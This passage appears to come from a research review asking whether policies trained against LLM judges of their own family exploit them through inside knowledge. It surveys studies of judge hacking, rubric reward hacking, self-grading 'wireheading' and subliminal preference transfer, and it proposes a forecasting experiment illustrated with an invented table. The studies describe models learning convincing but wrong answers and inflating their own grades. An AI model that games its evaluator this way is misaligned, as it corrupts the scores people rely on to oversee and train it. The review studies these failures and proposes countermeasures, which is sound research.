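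*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some evidence for the other side. It reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict the explaining models' behavior. Explanations by models from different families helped less, even when those models were stronger. But the paper did not test explanations by other models in the same family, which might have helped just as much. If so, the advantage would come from shared family rather than self-knowledge.

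### Noticing an internal state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can detect what is happening inside them. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In the capital-letters case, Opus 4.1 reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

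An ability like this could in principle help a policy forecast its judge's scores. A model that could detect how surprising a text was to it would have the access to its own likelihoods that the models in the grammar experiments mostly seemed to lack. But the success rate is low even for strong, artificial signals, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Nobody asked the models to report their reaction to a piece of writing or to predict a score from it.

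### Forecasting a judge's grade

Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *RPRA*. They wanted small models to pass difficult questions on to larger ones, so they asked 11 models to predict, before answering, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions covered medicine, general facts, competition math, university exams and scientific programming. Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and one of the 11 forecasters.

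Larger models, especially those trained to reason, often predicted their grades fairly well. Small models usually did no better than random guessing. The researchers then gave each model a report card listing its most common grade on each set of questions. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 67 percentage points on general facts and 59 points on medicine. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so without the report card it must have been at most 33% on general facts and 41% on medicine, compared with 33% for random guessing among three grades.

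A model with exactly the same weights as the judge was poor at predicting that judge's grades in these two subjects. The test was hard, though, because the forecaster had to predict the grade before writing its answer and without seeing the judge's rubric. The judge saw all 11 answers together, along with any reference answer. Some of the errors may also have been replies in the wrong format. Still, the result shows that shared weights are not enough when the policy doesn't know what the judge will read or which criteria it will apply.

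The report card helped because it contained information about past grades, and an outsider could read it too. Fine-tuning on past grades had a similar effect, raising average accuracy by 52 points for Llama 3.2 1B but by only 7 for the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

Ashley and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. It graded more harshly, but report cards still generally helped. The forecasters included several Llama models and a smaller GPT-OSS model, but they don't report whether each family was better at predicting its own judge. That comparison would be difficult to interpret because each model forecast grades for its own answers, and the grades of a weak model that fails every math problem are easy to predict.

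In a related task, Zeng and colleagues trained each model to predict the score from 1 to 10 that a judge would give its behavior in a long conversation after someone edited an earlier message. This training made GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B better at a broader set of self-prediction questions but made Qwen3-8B worse at them. The researchers compared self-prediction with predictions by other models on simpler tasks, where the target was a model's answer rather than a judge's score.

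An outsider can also forecast scores fairly well with little information. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) collected 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five Llama and Gemma models and graded them with reward models, which output a score directly. They then fitted a linear formula that predicted a model's average score from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. On new prompts, the formula explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in one reward model's average scores, depending on which model had written the responses.

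A policy could match that performance just by knowing which questions are easy, so high accuracy alone is not evidence of inside knowledge. But the formula gives the same forecast for every response to a question, so, like the equal bonus, it cannot predict which of four responses GRPO will reward.

None of these experiments compares a model's forecasts for judges from its own family with its forecasts for other judges, and no such comparison seems to have been published.

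### The missing experiment

The comparison needs several forecasters and several judges, with every forecaster predicting every judge's verdicts on the same responses. One forecaster and one judge are not enough, because some models forecast better than others and some judges are easier to predict. The invented results below show the problem:

| Forecaster | Correct forecasts for Qwen judge | Correct forecasts for Llama judge |
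|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 74% | 70% |
| Llama | 69% | 67% |

The Qwen forecaster predicts the Qwen judge five points better than the Llama forecaster does, but it also predicts the Llama judge three points better, so most of its lead on the Qwen judge is general skill rather than inside knowledge. Average accuracy is 70.5% within families and 69.5% across families, which leaves a family advantage of one point. Awuni and colleagues applied the same correction to judges' preferences, with candidates in place of forecasters.

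Forecasters should state probabilities, so that researchers can compare Brier scores as well as the share of correct forecasts. They should also receive the responses in the same order as the judge, since order alone predicts many verdicts. To control for quality, researchers could use pairs with an answer key, or pairs that human readers rate as equal, and check whether forecasters still predict judges from their own family better. Every forecaster should get the same sample of the judge's past verdicts, because a policy trained against a judge will have learned its habits whether or not the two models are related.

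The judges should include an identical copy of each policy, an earlier version and a larger sibling, since an advantage in predicting one may not extend to the others. Song and colleagues' control, which measures how often each forecaster's own verdicts agree with each judge's, would show whether being from the same family helps prediction beyond the effect of similar judgments.

Researchers could then find out which method the policy uses by changing one thing at a time. Withholding the judge's rubric should make forecasts less accurate if the policy produces them by answering the judge's prompt. Replacing words with synonyms without changing the quality should change forecasts based on likelihood. Comparing forecasts made with and without the authors' names would show how much inferring authorship improves the policy's forecasts.

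The experiment would need roughly 16,000 pairs of responses with two families, or about 5,500 with four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point advantage, if errors in the different forecaster–judge combinations were independent. Awuni and colleagues have prepared all 9,312 of their judgments for release, and researchers could ask models to forecast those verdicts without running the judges again. But the judgments cover only 1,164 different pairs, so researchers could reliably detect only an advantage of about two points or more.

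## What happens when policies are trained against judges of their own family

Until researchers run such a forecasting experiment, training provides an indirect test. If sharing a family with a judge gives a policy useful information about it, training should inflate that judge's scores faster or further than an unrelated judge's. A rise in the related judge's scores proves little by itself, because training tends to raise whatever the reward measures.

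### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of grade-school math. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem, then judged them without seeing the correct solution. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimization on pairs of answers to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected. The policy had to answer in a fixed format without thinking first, which kept its accuracy low.

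After two rounds of training on the judge's rewards, the model accepted 94% of its own answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's rewards caused the gap to widen.

Policy and judge were the same model, so the judge might have become more lenient during training. To check, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge the wrong answers to 128 problems. The frozen copy's false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

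### How other judges responded to the same answers

Zhou also showed the answers to four judges that were not used in training. A judge that already accepts most wrong answers can rise by only a few percentage points. Gemma, for example, started at 76%, so it could rise by at most 24 points. The table therefore also gives the change in log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of acceptances to rejections. A rise of 1.64 multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 5.2, and a rise of 0.35 by about 1.4.

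| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 25.5 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 24.8 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 19.7 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 15.4 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 8.8 | 0.35 |

In percentage points, the policy's own model moved most, followed by its siblings and then the unrelated judges, as expected from the inside-knowledge argument. In log-odds, however, Gemma moved about as much as Qwen3-8B and more than Qwen3-14B. The two unrelated judges, Gemma and Llama, differ by 0.89, almost as much as Llama differs from Qwen3-8B.

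Llama's small rise also makes it look more resistant than it was. Its acceptance of *correct* answers fell from 75% to 65%, while the other judges' changed by less than two points. Llama apparently became less likely to accept the trained policy's answers in general, perhaps because of their new style. The difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank by 70%, compared with 72% for Qwen3-8B and 56% for Qwen3-14B. By that measure, Llama lost about as much of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as the two Qwen3 judges did.

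The table shows how well the errors carried over to judges that had not set the rewards. Zhou made a more direct comparison by training a Qwen policy with Llama as its judge. The gap between acceptance and accuracy ended at 0.40, against 0.61 when Qwen3-4B judged itself. But Llama accepted fewer wrong answers from the start. If Llama's acceptance rates on the full test set also held for the smaller set of problems used here, the gap started at about 0.26 with Llama and 0.44 with Qwen, then grew by similar amounts, roughly 0.14 and 0.17. The difference in growth is smaller than the 0.09 by which Llama's results varied between runs.

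Training a Gemma policy on its own verdicts gave similar results. Gemma's acceptance rate rose clearly in three of five runs, and its false-positive rate in those runs rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Qwen3-4B then judged the answers from two of those three runs, and its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. Qwen3-4B is from another family and had no influence on the training, but its false-positive rate rose about as much as Gemma's.

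In the other two Gemma runs, acceptance did not rise. All five runs paired the same policy with the same judge, so any inside knowledge of the judge was available in every run. Whether the policy found answers that its judge overrated seems to have depended on chance.

### A shared weakness for plausible answers

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer can only assess whether an answer looks correct. Some wrong answers look correct to judges from every developer, and training makes the policy produce more of them. After training, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted the same 581 wrong answers, only 17% more than the roughly 497 expected if each had made its mistakes independently. Much of the overlap therefore comes from each judge accepting most wrong answers.

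Better evidence comes from an experiment that rewarded the policy only when a panel of judges from all three families accepted an answer. The share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

The amount of inflation also depends on how often the policy is wrong. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

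$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. Qwen3-4B got 21% of problems right before training, so the gap could be as large as 0.79, and it reached 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, it got 84% right on a related test, and the gap after training was 0.09. The policy and the judge were the same model in both cases, so their relationship cannot explain the difference.

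Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This cut the judge's false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was in view throughout. When the judge was only told to recompute the problem, the rate was still 72%. A judge that follows Zhou's rule accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems on its own, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%.

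Answering first removed most of the judge's errors, even though the judge was still the same model as the policy and read the same text. But this remedy depends on the judge and the policy making different mistakes, so it will not help if both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The judge also has to be able to solve the problem, and the problem needs an answer that can be matched exactly. When Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, committing to a solution first reduced inflation for an 8B judge but slightly increased it for a 1.7B judge.

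### Judges of similar size from three families

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to the comparison needed to test the inside-knowledge argument, because judges from several families each set the reward for the same policies. Wang trained Qwen 2.5 policies with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on grade-school math, using group-relative scoring. The judges were frozen models that were given no reference answer and rated only whether the policy's final answer was correct.

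Since the judges began with different false-positive rates, Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error each judge used up:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has an *h* of 0.5. Wang also measured each judge's skill before training, as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). These are the results for the 0.5B policy:

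| Judge | Skill before training | Steps until *h* reached 0.3 | *h* in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 |

Among judges of similar size, the Qwen judge never had the highest *h*. At 7B to 8B, it had the lowest by a wide margin and resisted the policy longest. With the 1.5B policy, *h* reached 0.65 for the 3B Qwen judge and 0.80 for the 3B Llama judge.

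One result does fit the inside-knowledge argument. With the 0.5B policy, the 3B Qwen judge reached an *h* of 0.5 after about 26 steps and the 3B Llama judge after about 39, even though the Qwen judge was more skilled. With the 1.5B policy, they took 37 and 46 steps. Style may explain part of the delay with the Llama judge. Under that judge, some policies switched from the answer format they had learned to "The answer is", a common Llama phrasing. The switch may have taken extra steps, and the policies could have learned it from the scores alone.

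### Separating family from judging skill

The 7B Qwen judge was also the most skilled judge before training. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, more skilled judges ended with a lower *h* (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). This judge's skill might therefore have hidden an advantage that a Qwen policy had against it.

Comparing judges of similar skill, whatever their size, partly avoids this problem. With the 0.5B policy, three judges with a skill of 0.83 to 0.84 finished at 0.85 (OLMo), 0.82 (Qwen) and 0.67 (Llama). Three others with a skill of 0.74 to 0.76 finished at 0.99 (OLMo), 0.98 (Qwen) and 0.83 (Llama). In both groups, the Qwen judge did about as badly as the OLMo judge and worse than the Llama judge. Zhou's log-odds show the same pattern, with Gemma in place of OLMo. Llama judges seem harder for Qwen policies, but belonging to another family cannot be the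 whole reason, because OLMo and Gemma are also from other families.

Matching judges on skill could also hide a real family effect. A judge that shares the policy's mistakes will miss more of them, which lowers its measured skill before training begins.

The most closely related pair in Wang's study was the 1.5B policy and the 1.5B Qwen judge, which were developed from the same base model. The judge finished at 0.97 against this policy and at 0.98 against the smaller one. A 0.6B judge from the later Qwen3 generation also reached 0.98 against the 1.5B policy. These scores are too close to the maximum to show whether the closer relationship gave the policy an extra advantage.

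Wang also tested whether the errors carried over to another family by having the 3B Llama judge score wrong answers that had convinced Qwen judges. Llama was hardly affected by answers that had convinced the 1.5B Qwen judge, and only partly affected by those that had convinced the larger Qwen judges. The weakness for plausible answers may therefore be less widely shared than Zhou's results suggest. However, Wang tried only Llama, which already seemed the hardest family for Qwen policies to mislead.

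The study had two to four runs per combination, one type of task and no policy larger than 1.5B, so it can't rule out a modest family effect. Every policy was a Qwen model, and the 7B Qwen judge might also have been the hardest for a Llama or OLMo policy to mislead. Separating a family effect from differences between judges would require policies from several families.

### When a model sets its own grade

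In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B complete a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure set the reward.

On one-sentence news summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when its own grade counted toward it, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When Llama did not grade itself and was rewarded only by the outside measure, its accuracy was about 0.20. The researchers measured accuracy by word overlap with a reference summary. This method can underrate a good summary that uses different words, but that cannot account for such a large gap.

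The model had nothing to predict in this case, because the grade was part of its own output. Training made high grades more probable, as it would any other rewarded output. A policy that predicts a related judge can be wrong, because it doesn't control the judge's verdict.

The models also overrated their summaries when their grades had no effect on the reward. The average grade was then about 0.55 above accuracy, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so control over the reward explains only part of the inflation.

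In Zhou's experiment, the policy and judge were also the same model, but the training pairs contained only answers, so training did not directly reward the model for giving higher grades. The frozen judge's grades confirmed that the answers had changed.

### Finding a judge's errors by trial and error

If the judge overrates some of the policy's answers, repeated updates can train the policy to produce whatever the judge rewards, even if the policy has no internal model of the judge. Inflated scores therefore do not show that the policy can predict its judge.

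Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how well this simple process predicts what a policy learns. They trained a Qwen 2.5 1.5B policy against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept. Before training, they calculated each kind's *exposure*, which is the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

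Here *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is how often the policy already gives that kind of answer, and *f* is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses, an answer that the policy gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 50% of the time earns about 2.6 rewards per step. One that the policy gives 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2.

Policies learned to exploit their judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first kind of answer to take over had the highest exposure, but it had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six. A policy that could foresee its judge's verdicts should favor the answers most likely to pass, but the policy's existing habits also mattered.

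The researchers had planted these answers in the policy's earlier training data because the policy almost never gave them otherwise. They also ran three trials without planted answers against the most vulnerable judge, a math-tuned Qwen 2.5 model the same size as the policy. The policy did not exploit any of these weaknesses within 300 steps, although the two models were closely related.

A policy can also find biases in a judge that it could not have predicted from its own preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added arbitrary bonuses to a Qwen judge's scores, such as extra credit for certain words. A Qwen3-4B policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight setups, after 68 to 478 steps. In the other two, the rewarded behavior was probably too rare for the policy to come across it.

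Policies also inflate the scores they get from unrelated judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 policies with OpenAI models as judges, which checked answers against a list of criteria. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Neither judge shares a family with the policies, so family cannot explain the difference.

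In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 against Qwen3 judges. Most policies reached nearly the maximum score, regardless of family. The Llama policy, the only non-Qwen one, also did best with a judge it had not been trained against. These results are weaker evidence against a family advantage than they appear, because the researchers had first tuned the judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B.

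### A family effect that needs no forecast

A policy's relation to its judge can still affect training in other ways. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, small Llama and Qwen policies wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model that the researchers had given a preference for one animal. Although the policy was trained only on scores for its own lists, its preferences moved toward the judge's animal in 18 of 46 valid setups. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 6%.

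The researchers detected no transfer in any setup when the judge came from the other family. They also found none with larger judges, including those from the policy's own family. Every judge's preference affected its scores, but which lists scored higher because of it varied by model. Only a judge that started from the same model as the policy reliably gave higher scores to the lists that would shift the policy's own preferences, and this did not require the policy to predict anything.

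Shared ancestry may also affect how much a policy improves. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that performance after training dropped significantly when the policy and the reward model came from different starting models. This result concerns the trained policy's quality, not inflated scores.

So even if a future study found that scores rise faster with a related judge, the reason could be shared weights and not forecasting.
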